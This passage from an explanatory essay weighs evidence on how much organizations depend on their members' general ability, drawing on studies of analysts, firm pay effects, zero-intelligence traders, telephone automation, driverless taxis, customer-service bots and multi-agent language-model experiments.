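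Yet analysts who moved performed about 20% worse on average, and had not recovered five years later. The decline was largest for those who left one of the six biggest banks for a smaller one. Those who moved between similar banks recovered after two years, and those who moved from a small bank to a big one often lost nothing. A later statistical study, *Can They Take It With Them*, also found no significant decline among analysts who brought teammates along. One analyst who left Merrill Lynch spent three days getting information that an assistant there would have found in under an hour.

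The researchers measured performance by an annual magazine ranking in which investors scored analysts on their forecasts and knowledge, but also on service and accessibility. Moving to a bank with a weak sales team could therefore lower an analyst's score even if the analysis was just as good. Analysts may also change jobs just after their best year, in which case their scores would have fallen anyway. That timing can't easily explain why the fall depended on where they went, unless the big banks were better at spotting analysts who were still improving.

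The difference is also hard to credit to structure because an analyst who moves gets new colleagues as well as a new structure. A big bank has better databases and procedures than a small one, but it may also have abler assistants, salespeople and research directors. The weaving plants are better evidence on this point because almost everyone stayed where they were.

Other studies suggest that local knowledge matters most where people depend on one another. *In with the Old* (Keller, 2021) compared 2,053 people who returned to a large health care organization with 10,858 new hires. The returners did better at first, especially in jobs that required more coordination with colleagues. *Hitting the ground running* (Barthelemy, 2025) found that in European football, changing clubs hurt a player's performance more when the player's tasks were closely tied to those of teammates.

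Groysberg and colleagues also cite research on 2,086 mutual fund managers that attributed 30% of a fund's performance to the manager and 70% to the institution. That split applies only to funds run by trained professionals. The manager's share would probably have been much larger if some funds had been run by people chosen at random from the general population.

### What pay can reveal about firms

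Economists follow job changers across whole countries, but they usually have records of what people earned and not of what they achieved. Suppose that people who move from firm A to firm B typically gain 10%, while people who move from B to A lose about as much. The difference then seems to belong to the firms. If someone earns more than their colleagues at every firm they join, that difference seems to belong to the person. With enough moves, economists can estimate both from the equation

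log(pay) = worker effect + firm effect + adjustments for age and the like + unexplained remainder.

Because the equation adds logarithms, a firm effect is a percentage difference in pay. A firm with a high effect pays everybody, from cleaner to director, the same percentage more than they would get elsewhere.

According to *How Much Should We Trust Estimates of Firm Effects and Worker Sorting*, studies of this kind typically attributed around 20% of the variation in earnings to firms. That is probably too high. If only one or two people have moved between a small firm and the rest of the economy, a lucky raise for one of them makes it look as if the firm pays everyone more. Such accidents make firms look more different than they are. In recent French data, the standard equation gives firms about 6% of the variation in pay, and another 9% comes from the tendency of highly paid workers to gather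 in high-paying firms.

The 6% figure is based on pay, so it doesn't measure how much an organization contributes to what its members achieve. Firms can pay well because they face a strong union, have little competition or offer unpleasant work, and none of these makes them more competent. A competent firm can also pay the going rate and keep the gains. Bloom and colleagues estimated that the new practices raised profits by about $325,000 a year per plant, and a study of weavers' wages would have missed whatever part of this the owners kept. The worker effect also includes schooling, reputation, negotiating skill and employers' prejudices, as well as any general intelligence.

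Another problem is the equation's additive and static form, which *A Users’ Guide to Uncovering Worker and Firm Effects* (2026) lists among those that economists still have to deal with. Additive means that a firm raises everyone's pay by the same percentage, so the equation leaves out interactions like the one between ability and structure in the invented office. Static means that pay depends on where someone works now and not on where they worked before, which does not fit an analyst who needs two years to get used to a new bank.

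### When a member dies

Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024), in *How Substitutable Are Workers*, used sudden deaths to study how much a firm depends on a particular person. Comparing firms does not show this, and resignations are not much help because people often quit when a firm is already in trouble. Using German social security records, the researchers found about 34,000 firms with fewer than 30 employees in which a worker had died unexpectedly. They left out anyone who had been in hospital or off sick for a long time in the previous five years, and compared each firm with similar firms where nobody had died.

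After a worker died, the other employees' earnings rose by about 0.6% in the following year, and they became more likely to stay. Over five years, their combined extra pay came to about €4,241, or 13% of the dead worker's annual earnings. If a firm could immediately hire someone just as good at the going wage, a death should not change what it is willing to pay the other employees. The firms were apparently paying more to keep people who already knew the work.

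The rise went mostly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died, since they could most easily take over some of the work. When a manager or a highly specialized worker died, the pay of people in other occupations fell, presumably because their work was worth less without someone to direct it or to do the part they couldn't. Workers also seemed harder to replace where few people in the area had the right skills.

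Jäger and colleagues estimated from these changes in pay that replacing a worker cost between 65% and 278% of the worker's annual salary. Surveys that ask firms about hiring and training usually find a cost of about one month's pay. Jäger and colleagues' estimates also include the cost of keeping the remaining staff and the loss of someone who knew the firm well, but they depend on an economic model of how firms set wages. The lowest estimate comes from a version of the model in which colleagues may have earned more partly by working longer hours.

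A loss of two or three years' salary would hurt a firm of ten people, but many such firms could survive it. The study therefore suggests that most members are expensive to lose but not indispensable. It can't show how many are indispensable, because the researchers followed only workplaces that stayed in the records under the same number. A bakery that closed when its baker died would not appear. The researchers also had no data on output, but they cite an earlier study by the economist Adam Isen, which found that a firm's revenue fell by more than its wage bill after a worker died, so the worker had been producing more than they cost.

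Closures would be hard to interpret anyway. One of the 17 Indian weaving firms was shutting down in 2017 after its owner died with no close male relatives to take over, and the site was worth more as housing. This is better evidence about family custom and land prices in Mumbai than about whether anyone else could have run the plant.

### People on both sides of every comparison

A 17% gain from better routines with the same staff is strong evidence that structure matters. But generalists staffed all the weaving plants and took over from the workers who died in Germany, so neither study shows what the same structure would achieve with narrow devices.

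Some of the 38 practices would probably have worked even if the people in the plants had been much less intelligent. A simple device could count the yarn every evening and order more when stocks fell below a set level. A fixed schedule could determine when to service a loom. These practices could have cut waste even if nobody in a plant understood anything about cloth.

Other practices gave people information and left them to decide how to use it. When the plants catalogued their surplus yarn, they sent samples to the designers in Mumbai, who could plan new fabrics around it. When the records showed that a design with complex stitching caused many defects, managers could drop it from the catalogue. A rule could remove any design whose defect rate passed a limit, but it might also remove one that an important customer was waiting for. The experiment measured the gain from all the practices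 together, so it can't show how much of the 17% depended on people's ability to interpret the new information.

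## Replacing people with simple machines

People filled every role in the tests so far. A stricter test is to give a role to a machine that can do only the task listed for that role.

### Traders that bid at random

The cleanest experiment of this kind used a market instead of a firm. In a continuous double auction, the system behind most large financial exchanges, buyers can name bids and sellers can name asking prices at any moment. When a bid reaches an ask, the two traders make a deal at whichever price came first. In the laboratory version, the experimenter gives each buyer a private value, the amount a unit is worth to that buyer, and each seller a private cost. A buyer with a value of $80 who pays $60 earns $20.

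The economist Vernon Smith showed in 1962 that even a handful of people trading this way soon settle near the equilibrium price, at which buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. Economists generally assumed that the traders' pursuit of profit produced this result.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, recalls how he came to doubt that a market's competence comes from the intelligence of its traders. In the late 1980s he taught a course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon University. His students traded by hand, wrote programs to trade for them, and then asked him to enter a program of his own. He and his colleague Dan Gode wrote a one-line strategy. A seller picks a random number between its cost and $200, and a buyer picks a random number between zero and its value. The program has no memory, learns nothing and uses no information about other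 traders. When a market of 12 copies did about as well as a market of students, Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug.

The measure of success was allocative efficiency, which is the traders' total gain divided by the largest total gain any set of trades could have produced. For example, in a small invented market, each person can trade one unit.

| Buyer | Value | Seller | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
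| Ann | 10 | Dot | 2 |
| Ben | 8 | Eli | 5 |
| Cal | 4 | Flo | 9 |

If Ann buys from Dot for 6, each of them gains 4. If Ann pays only 3, she gains 7 and Dot gains 1. The total is 8 either way, because the price only determines how they split the difference between Ann's value and Dot's cost. The total gain is largest when Ann and Ben buy from Dot and Eli, at 18 − 7 = 11.

Now suppose that Cal trades first and buys Dot's unit for 3, which produces a total gain of 2. Ann buys from Eli, which adds 5, and Ben buys nothing because Flo's cost is higher than his value. Nobody has lost money, but the total gain is only 7, so efficiency is 7/11, or 64%.

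Suppose that random programs do the trading, that one randomly chosen buyer meets one randomly chosen seller at a time, and that no price can exceed 10. If the programs can name any price from 0 to 10, every unit is eventually sold, including those that should have stayed with their sellers. The total gain is then 22 − 16 = 6, or 55% efficiency. If the programs can't name a price that would lose them money, Ann and Dot agree in 40% of their meetings, but Cal and Dot agree in only about 6%, since Cal never bids more than 4. Bad trades can still happen, but good ones usually happen first. Over all the possible orders of trading, this market reaches the full gain of 11 about 80% of the time, and its average efficiency is about 92%.

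Gode and Sunder (1993) reported the real experiment in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*. They used five markets with different values and costs. Ladley (2012) writes in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* that 12 business students or 12 programs traded in each market, the students for four minutes and the programs for 30 seconds. *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design* (2009) reproduces the efficiency figures.

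| Market | People | Random programs that can't trade at a loss | Random programs with no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 99.9% | 90.0% |
| 2 | 99.1% | 99.2% | 90.0% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 99.0% | 76.7% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 98.2% | 48.8% |
| 5 | 90.2% | 97.1% | 86.0% |

The programs that couldn't make a loss scored 98.7% on average, and the people scored 97.6%. The programs' lead comes entirely from the fifth market. In the other four, the people averaged 99.5% and the programs 99.1%.

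Because the programs are simple, Gode and Sunder could also calculate what each rule of the auction contributes. They looked at the worst case, in which a huge number of buyers like Cal compete with one buyer like Ann. If someone hands out the goods at random, expected efficiency can fall to zero. Sunder reports that the minimum rises to 75% if traders must honour their bids and the best price wins. Letting sellers as well as buyers name prices raises it to 81% if traders can keep bidding, but with a single round of bids the minimum is only 50%.

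The minimum is this high because a buyer who values the good at very little rarely bids highest. A buyer who often bids highest must value the good nearly as much as Ann does, so little is lost when that buyer gets it. This works even if no trader understands it. In this market, structure supplies a competence that no member has, which is what Drexler hoped for.

### What the programs lacked and what they were given

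Besides trading efficiently, human traders find the equilibrium price. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the random programs can miss it badly when supply and demand are not roughly mirror images of each other. In an extreme case, every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than the buyers need. Competition between people would push the price down to about 50, but the random sellers ask for anything between 50 and 200, so the average price stays well above 50 however long they trade. *Time Matters* (2021) also gives a flat supply curve as an example where zero intelligence is not enough.

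Cliff and Bruten accepted that the auction's rules account for much of the market's efficiency. To correct the prices, they gave each program a profit margin that it raised or lowered slightly after seeing what other traders bid and accepted. These programs behaved much more like people. In some markets, their profits were about ten times closer to the theoretical equilibrium profits than the random programs' profits were.

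So prices do require some intelligence from the traders, but a program that adjusts one number has about as little general intelligence as a thermostat. In 2001, IBM researchers showed that this program and another simple learning program outperformed human traders (Cliff, 2021, *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*). According to *An Investigation Report on Auction Mechanism Design*, the programs in IBM's markets earned about 20% more than the people.

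Gjerstad and Shachat made a deeper objection in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2021). Gode and Sunder had described the ban on losses as a budget limit and counted it among the rules of the market. But an exchange can only stop a buyer from spending money she doesn't have, not from paying more than a good is worth to her, because it doesn't know how much she values the good. To enforce the ban, the exchange would have to make each buyer reveal that value and take away any money she had beyond it.

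The ban is therefore part of the traders' behaviour. Economists call it individual rationality, meaning that people make only trades that leave them no worse off. Since the programs without the ban did much worse under the same auction rules, Gjerstad and Shachat conclude that efficiency depends on behaviour as well as structure. They also deny that prices in the random markets settle. In a typical trading period, the standard deviation of prices was 8.53 with the random programs, compared with 1.70 with people.

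They seem to be right about the ban. Sunder himself now calls it a weak form of individual rationality and says traders need "the judgment to avoid losses". The experiment therefore found that traders need a minimum level of ability, but a very low one, since they only have to be able to tell which of two numbers is larger.

A bigger problem with applying this to organizations is that the experimenter told each program exactly what a unit was worth. A real buyer of steel has to work that out from the orders she expects, the machines she has and what her customers will tolerate. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* likewise argues that the traders would need more cognitive skills without some of the model's simplifying assumptions. General intelligence could be essential to a market and still not show up in this experiment, because someone had used it to set the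 values before trading began.

The experiments also give a reason not to judge a structure by how clever its members are. In 1990 the Santa Fe Institute held a tournament for 30 trading programs. The winner waited until a buyer and a seller had almost agreed, then stepped in and took the deal. In later simulations, researchers let the more profitable programs multiply. Once programs like the winner became the majority, the market's efficiency fell, presumably because too few traders were left to negotiate.

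### How far a market resembles a firm

A double auction is an organization of sorts, since it has roles, rules and a result that nobody plans. But its members all do nearly the same small job, and they don't pass work to one another. Each trade adds its gain to the total separately. If Cal buys the wrong unit, the market loses some possible gains, but the other trades go ahead. In the firms of Kremer's O-ring model, by contrast, one bad step can ruin everyone else's work.

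An auction also has no exceptions to handle, because every message is a price and the rules cover every possible price. Office workers receive things their rules may not cover, such as an incomplete invoice or a phone call from a confused supplier.

Sunder and a colleague, Antoni Bosch-Domènech, made the setup more like a firm by linking several markets, so that traders could sell in one market what they had bought in the previous one. The random programs still did well, but efficiency declined when traders could hold stocks of goods between markets. Firms hold such stocks all the time, because they store one department's output until another department needs it.

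People are also probably harder to replace with simple machines in firms than in markets. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because arranging everything through prices is costly. If he was right, work inside firms is disproportionately the kind that people have found hard to reduce to bids and asks. The random traders show that structure can turn extremely limited members into a competent whole, but only for a task that suits structure unusually well.

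### Replacing telephone operators

A machine inside a firm has to fit in with everything else people do there. Connecting a telephone call looks like one of the simplest jobs in an organization. A light came on, the operator asked whom the caller wanted, and she plugged a wire into the right socket. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine to do this in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and was redirecting his calls. But AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, did not install its first dial telephones until 1919. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in 1978.

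*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives, newspapers and census records to explain why AT&T took so long to replace telephone operators with machines. One reason is that the early machines weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s produced no worthwhile savings, and the machines did not match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917.

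The operators also did much more than connect calls. They looked up numbers for callers who knew only a name or an address, sorted out wrong numbers and broken connections, passed on emergency calls, timed calls and wrote the tickets used for billing. The rest of the business had developed around them, from the design of the telephones to AT&T's pricing.

So AT&T had to change almost everything else. Callers in big cities were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and a dial with ten numbers could not take a name. AT&T put letters next to the numbers so that people could dial the start of the exchange's name. It issued new telephones and directories, rewired its exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. It hired temporary operators until the changeover. Its accountants had to deal with a business whose main cost was now equipment instead of wages, and regulators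 had to approve any change in prices.

The public had to learn to dial from newspaper announcements, films and demonstrations. Some customers were annoyed at having to do this themselves. Like the customers at Leidner's fast-food counter, they had taken over part of the work. An operator could make sense of "the doctor on Main Street", but with the machine, callers had to find the right number and dial it without a mistake.

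Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to explain why a company might reject a machine that works. Each activity, such as billing, involves a task of its own and also depends on call switching. The cost of the activity is

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of the two tasks automated) − β, if both tasks use the same technology.

Here α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using methods that fit together, which the company loses if the two tasks use different technologies. Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.2. If the company does both tasks by hand, the activity costs 1 − 0.2 = 0.80. If it automates only the switching, the cost rises to 1 − 0.15 = 0.85, because the new machine doesn't fit the old billing system. If it automates both tasks, the cost falls to 1 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.50.

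The substitution test leaves the organization's structure in place, and that structure developed around people. A machine can fail there and still succeed in a structure built for machines, so a failed substitution is weak evidence that the role needs general intelligence. If a machine succeeds after a complete redesign, that doesn't show that the old structure could have worked without people, but it does show that some structure can.

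Most of the 90-year delay had nothing to do with judgement either. Manual switching became slow and expensive as networks grew, because the number of possible pairs of callers grew too, to more than a billion in a town with 45,000 telephones. In a small town, a few operators could manage easily and the machine hardly paid for itself. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least begun to use mechanical switching, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500.

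Feigenbaum and Gross compared cities of up to 100,000 people before and after the change. The number of operators fell by nearly half. AT&T's engineers had predicted a fall of 70 to 80%, although they had larger cities in mind. The remaining operators handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies. They were older on average, which suggests that the company wanted more experienced people for this work.

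Telephone companies also employed more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers, managers and quality inspectors after the change, but these additions were small compared with the losses. Operators made up about 65% of the industry's workforce in 1920, so losing nearly half of them would by itself have cut employment by a little over 30%. The actual fall was about 30%. This comparison is rough and leaves out anyone who designed or built the switches in another city, but it makes it unlikely that the operators' work had simply moved to other telephone company employees.

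The case is therefore more evidence against the objection than for it. Operators used general intelligence every day, but connecting local calls didn't depend on it once AT&T had separated that task from the others. Feigenbaum and Gross considered whether mixing tasks in one job had held the company back, and decided it hadn't, because AT&T managed to give the other tasks to other workers. But the machines never had to do those other tasks, because people still did them.

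### The work that is left over

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why the tasks left to people after automation tend to be the hard ones. She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, where computers had taken over routine control and a human operator watched for trouble. A designer who thinks people are unreliable automates as much as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection that nobody has thought about as a job.

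Some of these tasks are harder for a person than the original job was. Experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour without missing things. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Operators who controlled a plant by hand knew what it had been doing all day, and some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who suddenly takes over from a computer because something unusual has happened has none of this knowledge.

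Skills also fade without practice. Bainbridge pointed out that an experienced operator who has spent years watching a machine may no longer be skilled at running it. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch the process to manual. She thought the automated plants of her time relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

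This means a substitution test can overstate the machine's success in its early years. The machine handles the routine cases, and people who learned the job before it arrived handle the rest. Twenty years later the machine is the same, but the people handling the other cases never got that practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

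In her paper, she argued from examples and did not measure how often automated plants fail for these reasons. She also described ways to avoid the problem. If stopping is cheap and safe, the machine can shut itself down when something goes wrong, so nobody has to take over in a hurry. An organization can therefore rely less on human judgement by making failures harmless, but this method doesn't work for a plane in the air.

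### How to read a replacement

The AT&T case and Bainbridge's work suggest how to judge an announcement that a machine has replaced people. An analyst should count the exceptions the machine sends to people, both as a share of cases and as a share of working time, since rare exceptions can take up a large part of the day. She should also list what the organization redesigned to suit the machine, and count the workers it added elsewhere, including contractors and suppliers' employees, and the customers who now do part of the work unpaid.

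Suppose a parcel company with 100 sorting clerks installs a sorting machine. It keeps 12 clerks for parcels with unreadable labels and hires eight technicians, and a contractor takes on five people to answer extra complaints. The company may announce that it has replaced 88 clerks, but the work now takes 25 people instead of 100. That is still a large saving, and the machine does most of the sorting. But this doesn't show that the company could manage without general intelligence, because the 12 clerks still supply it where the machine fails.

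Someone would have to run the operation without those 12 people to find out how much depends on them. The loss would be small if unreadable parcels just piled up in a corner, but total if they jammed the machine. Companies rarely do this on purpose, but it sometimes happens by accident.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, uses software to do a job that millions of people do. The software isn't simple, since it learned from an enormous amount of driving, but it can only drive. By November 2026, Waymo's cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. That month, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, in Fortune, reported the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

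A human driver can also read a newspaper, comfort a crying child and guess why a policeman is waving. Judging by those miles, driving passengers safely across a city requires very little of this, and the machine's attention more than compensates for whatever understanding it lacks.

Waymo's driverless cars have had more trouble with exceptions. On 11 November 2026, California barred them from freeways. According to Fortune, several had entered a stretch that was closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no crashes or injuries. It then stopped driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

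Most people understand that they should stop when a row of patrol cars blocks the road, even if they have never seen a roadblock before. The crash record doesn't include a failure to understand this, because there was no collision. But Waymo lost a whole category of trips because of it, so a rare exception affected the organization's results much more than its share of the miles would suggest.

Waymo also has people to help with exceptions. When a car can't interpret a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who might look at the camera images and confirm that a lane is closed. The software still does the driving. In February 2026 Waymo told US Senator Edward Markey that about 70 assistants were on duty at any one time for about 3,000 cars. If each assistant deals with one car at a time, at most about 2.3% of the fleet can get help at once. These numbers don't show how often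 cars request help. In 2023 the chief executive of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said that remote staff were assisting its cars 2 to 4% of the time. The New York Times reported that Cruise's staff stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles.

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco came close to testing what would happen if Waymo sent its assistants home. Traffic lights went out over much of the city. Waymo's software treated dead traffic lights as four-way stops, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of these junctions that day. But at some junctions the cars sent requests for an assistant to confirm, and so many requests arrived at once that the assistants fell behind. Cars stood still in the road, and Waymo suspended its service.

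Seventy people can look after 3,000 cars only as long as the cars run into trouble at different times. A car with a human driver already has someone in it who can decide what to do at a dead traffic light. An organization that moves its general intelligence into a small central office saves a lot of money on ordinary days, but it becomes vulnerable to anything that causes the same problem in many places at once. Waymo could program its cars to handle dead traffic lights without help, which would require no general intelligence, but it would still need people to deal with other problems it hadn't anticipated.

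Waymo has required a much smaller redesign than AT&T did. It maps streets in detail before it serves them, but cities haven't had to rebuild their roads for it. It employs or pays people to clean, charge, repair and retrieve the cars. In early 2026 it was also paying delivery drivers in Atlanta to shut doors that passengers had left open, which a taxi driver would have done without anyone thinking of it as part of the job.

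### When the machine is a generalist too

Some of the best-known recent replacements have been in customer service, but the machines involved are usually language models. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna said that the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents, that customers were as satisfied as before, and that the average time to deal with a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to less than two.

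In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, to work from home at flexible hours, so that customers could always reach a human. It also kept the assistant, and later that year said it was doing the work of 853 agents, although news reports often treated the return to hiring as proof that the replacement had failed.

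If people received the difficult third of the chats, the machine did less than two-thirds of the work. Klarna's figure of 700 agents was an estimate of the labour saved, not a count of people who had left. Many of its agents worked for outside firms, so its own payroll would not show how many had left or returned. The case is good evidence that a machine can deal with most customers' questions, but we can't reliably infer from it how many people the whole service needs.

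When a bot takes over calls, some of the work can move to other staff, and counting only the bot's calls will miss it. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service jobs because a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff's union said that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank admitted that it had been wrong to call the jobs redundant, apologized and let the staff keep them.

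Even a complete success at Klarna would have provided little evidence about Drexler's narrow parts, because the company replaced one kind of generalist with another. A language model that can explain a refund in Swedish can also do unrelated tasks, such as writing a poem.

The same is true of the most ambitious measure of replacement so far. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the agent's work was at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent did this on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

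At that rate, machines may soon be able to take over a large share of freelance work. But the index gives each project to an agent that can attempt any of the others, rather than dividing the work among bounded roles. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is therefore evidence that general ability no longer has to come from people, but it doesn't show that an organization can do without general ability. The random traders remain better evidence for that, though only for markets.

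## Swapping language models inside a fixed organization

Swapping one language model for another can show how much an organization's results depend on its members' ability, though not whether it needs generalists, because every language model is one. Teams of language models suit this test far better than human organizations do. In the human cases, more than one thing changed at once. The Army rewrote its manuals when it lowered its standards, and an analyst who left Merrill Lynch got new colleagues along with a new employer. The structure of an AI team consists of written instructions, a program that passes messages between members, and limits on what each member can see and do. An experimenter can keep all of this fixed, change the model, and run the same tasks again.

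Researchers call the members agents, meaning language models with a role and usually some tools. Canhui Liu (2026), in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, notes that people can copy, reset and redeploy agents with few social consequences. An agent can therefore attempt a task a second time without remembering the first, whereas the managers in Mumbai couldn't unlearn what the consultants had taught them. Agents also don't work to rule over pay. *TeamBench* (2026) assigns three models to three roles (planner, executor and verifier) in all 27 possible ways and gives every team the same 25 tasks, which a hospital could hardly do with its surgeons.

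Even with a fixed structure, the test can favor one model, because whoever wrote the instructions probably adjusted them until they worked well with that model. Another model may fail in that structure and do well in a slightly different one, as AT&T's switches did.

### A manager and a worker

In *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, Rui Liu (2026) built a small organization to fix software bugs. The bugs came from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of 300 problems users had reported in real Python projects, and a fix counted only if it passed the project's tests. Liu used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the strong model and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini as the weak one.

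The manager reads the bug report but can't open the code. It writes two or three small research tasks, such as finding a certain function and checking how it handles a missing value. Workers, who can open and run the code, do these tasks and report back in prose. After at most three rounds, the manager must write a plan listing the exact changes. A worker carries out the plan, at first with some discretion. If the manager rejects the result, the worker receives corrected instructions that it must follow exactly. An ordinary program moves the work from one phase to the next.

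In a simpler version, the worker fixes the bug in its own way and the manager only reviews the result. Liu also ran each model alone. The table shows how many bugs each arrangement fixed.

| Arrangement | 200 bugs | 50 of those bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 101 (51%) | 22 (44%) |
| Strong model alone | 120 (60%) | 29 (58%) |
| Strong manager only reviews weak worker | 106 of 199 (53%) | – |
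| Strong manager directs weak worker | 124 (62%) | 32 (64%) |
| Weak manager directs weak worker | not run | 21 (42%) |

With a strong manager directing it, the weak worker did about as well as the strong model alone, since the two-point difference is only four bugs and could easily be chance. By Liu's estimate, the strong model processed about 6,600 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per bug as a manager, compared with 30,000 when it did everything itself. But the workers used another 60,000, so the organization did more than twice as much processing for about the same result. It saves money only because the weak model is so cheap.

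Direction seems to have mattered much more than review, which added only two points to what the weak model could do alone. The comparison isn't entirely clean, because Liu improved the review version between batches of bugs. If the result holds up, it is a reason to be wary of relying on reviewers, because a reviewer can reject a bad fix but the worker still has to find the cause of the bug.

Liu says the weak manager made things worse, but the difference is one bug (21 versus 22), and two consecutive runs with the same settings once fixed five and then four bugs out of ten. It is safer to conclude that the structure brought no detectable benefit, although the team used about five times as many tokens as the weak model alone. With a strong manager, a team with the same structure fixed 11 more bugs out of 50, which is harder to attribute to chance. The weak manager's plans sounded sensible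 but named files that didn't exist or proposed changes that didn't address the cause of the bug, and the worker followed them.

The structure was also better suited to the strong manager. Liu compared three ways of instructing the worker on 50 bugs. Strict instructions throughout led to 26 fixes, freedom throughout to 27, and freedom followed by strictness to 32. The last became the standard version, so the 32 in the table is the best of three results. Nobody tested which instructions would have suited a weak manager.

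Liu concludes that one model can usefully direct another only if it is clearly more capable. The experiment can't show this, because Liu never ran a strong manager with a strong worker. The weak pair may have failed because its manager was weak rather than because the two were equals. Liu didn't try a weak manager with a strong worker either, but cites earlier research in which teams with weak coordinators and strong subordinates did 31% better on some tests than teams made up of one model.

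### Which role needs the ability

*Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) tests all four combinations of a weak or strong planner with a weak or strong executor on five sets of tasks, and uses the Shapley value to divide the gain from upgrading both between the two roles. On MedAgentBench, where the main difficulty in each question is choosing the right command for a medical software system, the better planner contributed 29 percentage points and the better executor 3. On tests of financial questions, mathematics and tool use, upgrading the executor helped at least as much as upgrading the planner.

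Ability matters most in whichever role has the hard part of the task. That role isn't always the manager's, because it depends on the task and on how the designer has divided it.

In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), managing seems to be the hard part. The worker was always Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that operates a computer. It completed 25.0% of tasks alone and 58.3% with Claude Opus 4.6 as its manager. Weaker managers also helped, but only slightly, so Liu's result that a weak manager adds nothing may not hold everywhere.

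In the successful versions of both experiments, a cheap model with limited ability did most of the work, while a much more capable one decided what to do. Like Waymo with its remote assistants, these teams needed less ability overall because they concentrated it in one role, but they did not do without it.

### An expert's division of one task

In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) put the same model in every role, which makes the effect of ability easier to see. They wrote 588 share-trading puzzles that are hard for a single model to solve but easy to divide into parts.

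In one puzzle, George, Kevin and Michael have each sold Nvidia shares that they haven't bought yet. The solver must work out who could have bought them earliest at a price low enough to make 1% on all his trades together. George's other trades cost $52,627 and earned $957, and he sold 64 Nvidia shares at $184.84, so he can pay at most $189.67 per share. The solver has to find these figures among price tables for many companies, do the same for Kevin and Michael, and then compare the dates.

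The researchers designed an organization for these puzzles by hand. One agent reads the question and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing a winner. A second finds the relevant trades and prices, and a third calculates the profits and the price each investor needs. An ordinary Python program passes the work between them, handles all the investors at the same time and picks the winner. For comparison, each model also answered every question five times on its own. Its most common answer counted as its choice.

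| Model in every role | Correct alone | Correct in the expert's organization |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 36.1% |
| GPT-5 | 57.0% | 96.5% |

The top and bottom rows form a two-by-two table like the one for the invented office. Organization added half a point to GPT-4o's score and 39.5 points to GPT-5's. If the effects of better organization and a better model had simply added together, GPT-5 in the expert's organization would have scored about 57.5%, so the other 39 points come from the interaction between them. This matches the version of the office table in which structure barely helps limited members. GPT-4o in a well-designed organization still scored far below GPT-5 working alone.

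The organization nearly eliminated its mistakes even though GPT-5 filled every role, which also counts against Liu's idea that a team needs a gap in ability between its members.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model what teams lose at handoffs. They cite this result and explain why GPT-4o gained so little. Models make more mistakes when they have to keep track of a lot of text. Dividing the task gives each agent less to read, which removes those mistakes, but it can't help a model that already makes many mistakes on short pieces of text. GPT-4o was such a model according to Jwalapuram and colleagues, who found that it kept failing to retrieve figures and calculate correctly.

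The researchers call this a competency floor, or ability floor, but the organization's benefit may instead rise steeply with the model's ability. They list six steps in solving a puzzle. Suppose all six have to go right, they are equally hard, and mistakes are independent. GPT-4o's scores then imply that it gets each step right about 78% of the time, with or without the organization (0.78⁶ ≈ 0.23). With the organization, GPT-5's success per step rises from about 91% to 99.4%, and GPT-OSS-120B's from 80% to 84%. As in Kremer's O-ring model, moderate differences in the quality of each step become large differences in the final result. A model somewhat better than GPT-4o might therefore gain something from the organization, but one task with three models can't show where the gains begin.

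### How much weight the floor can bear

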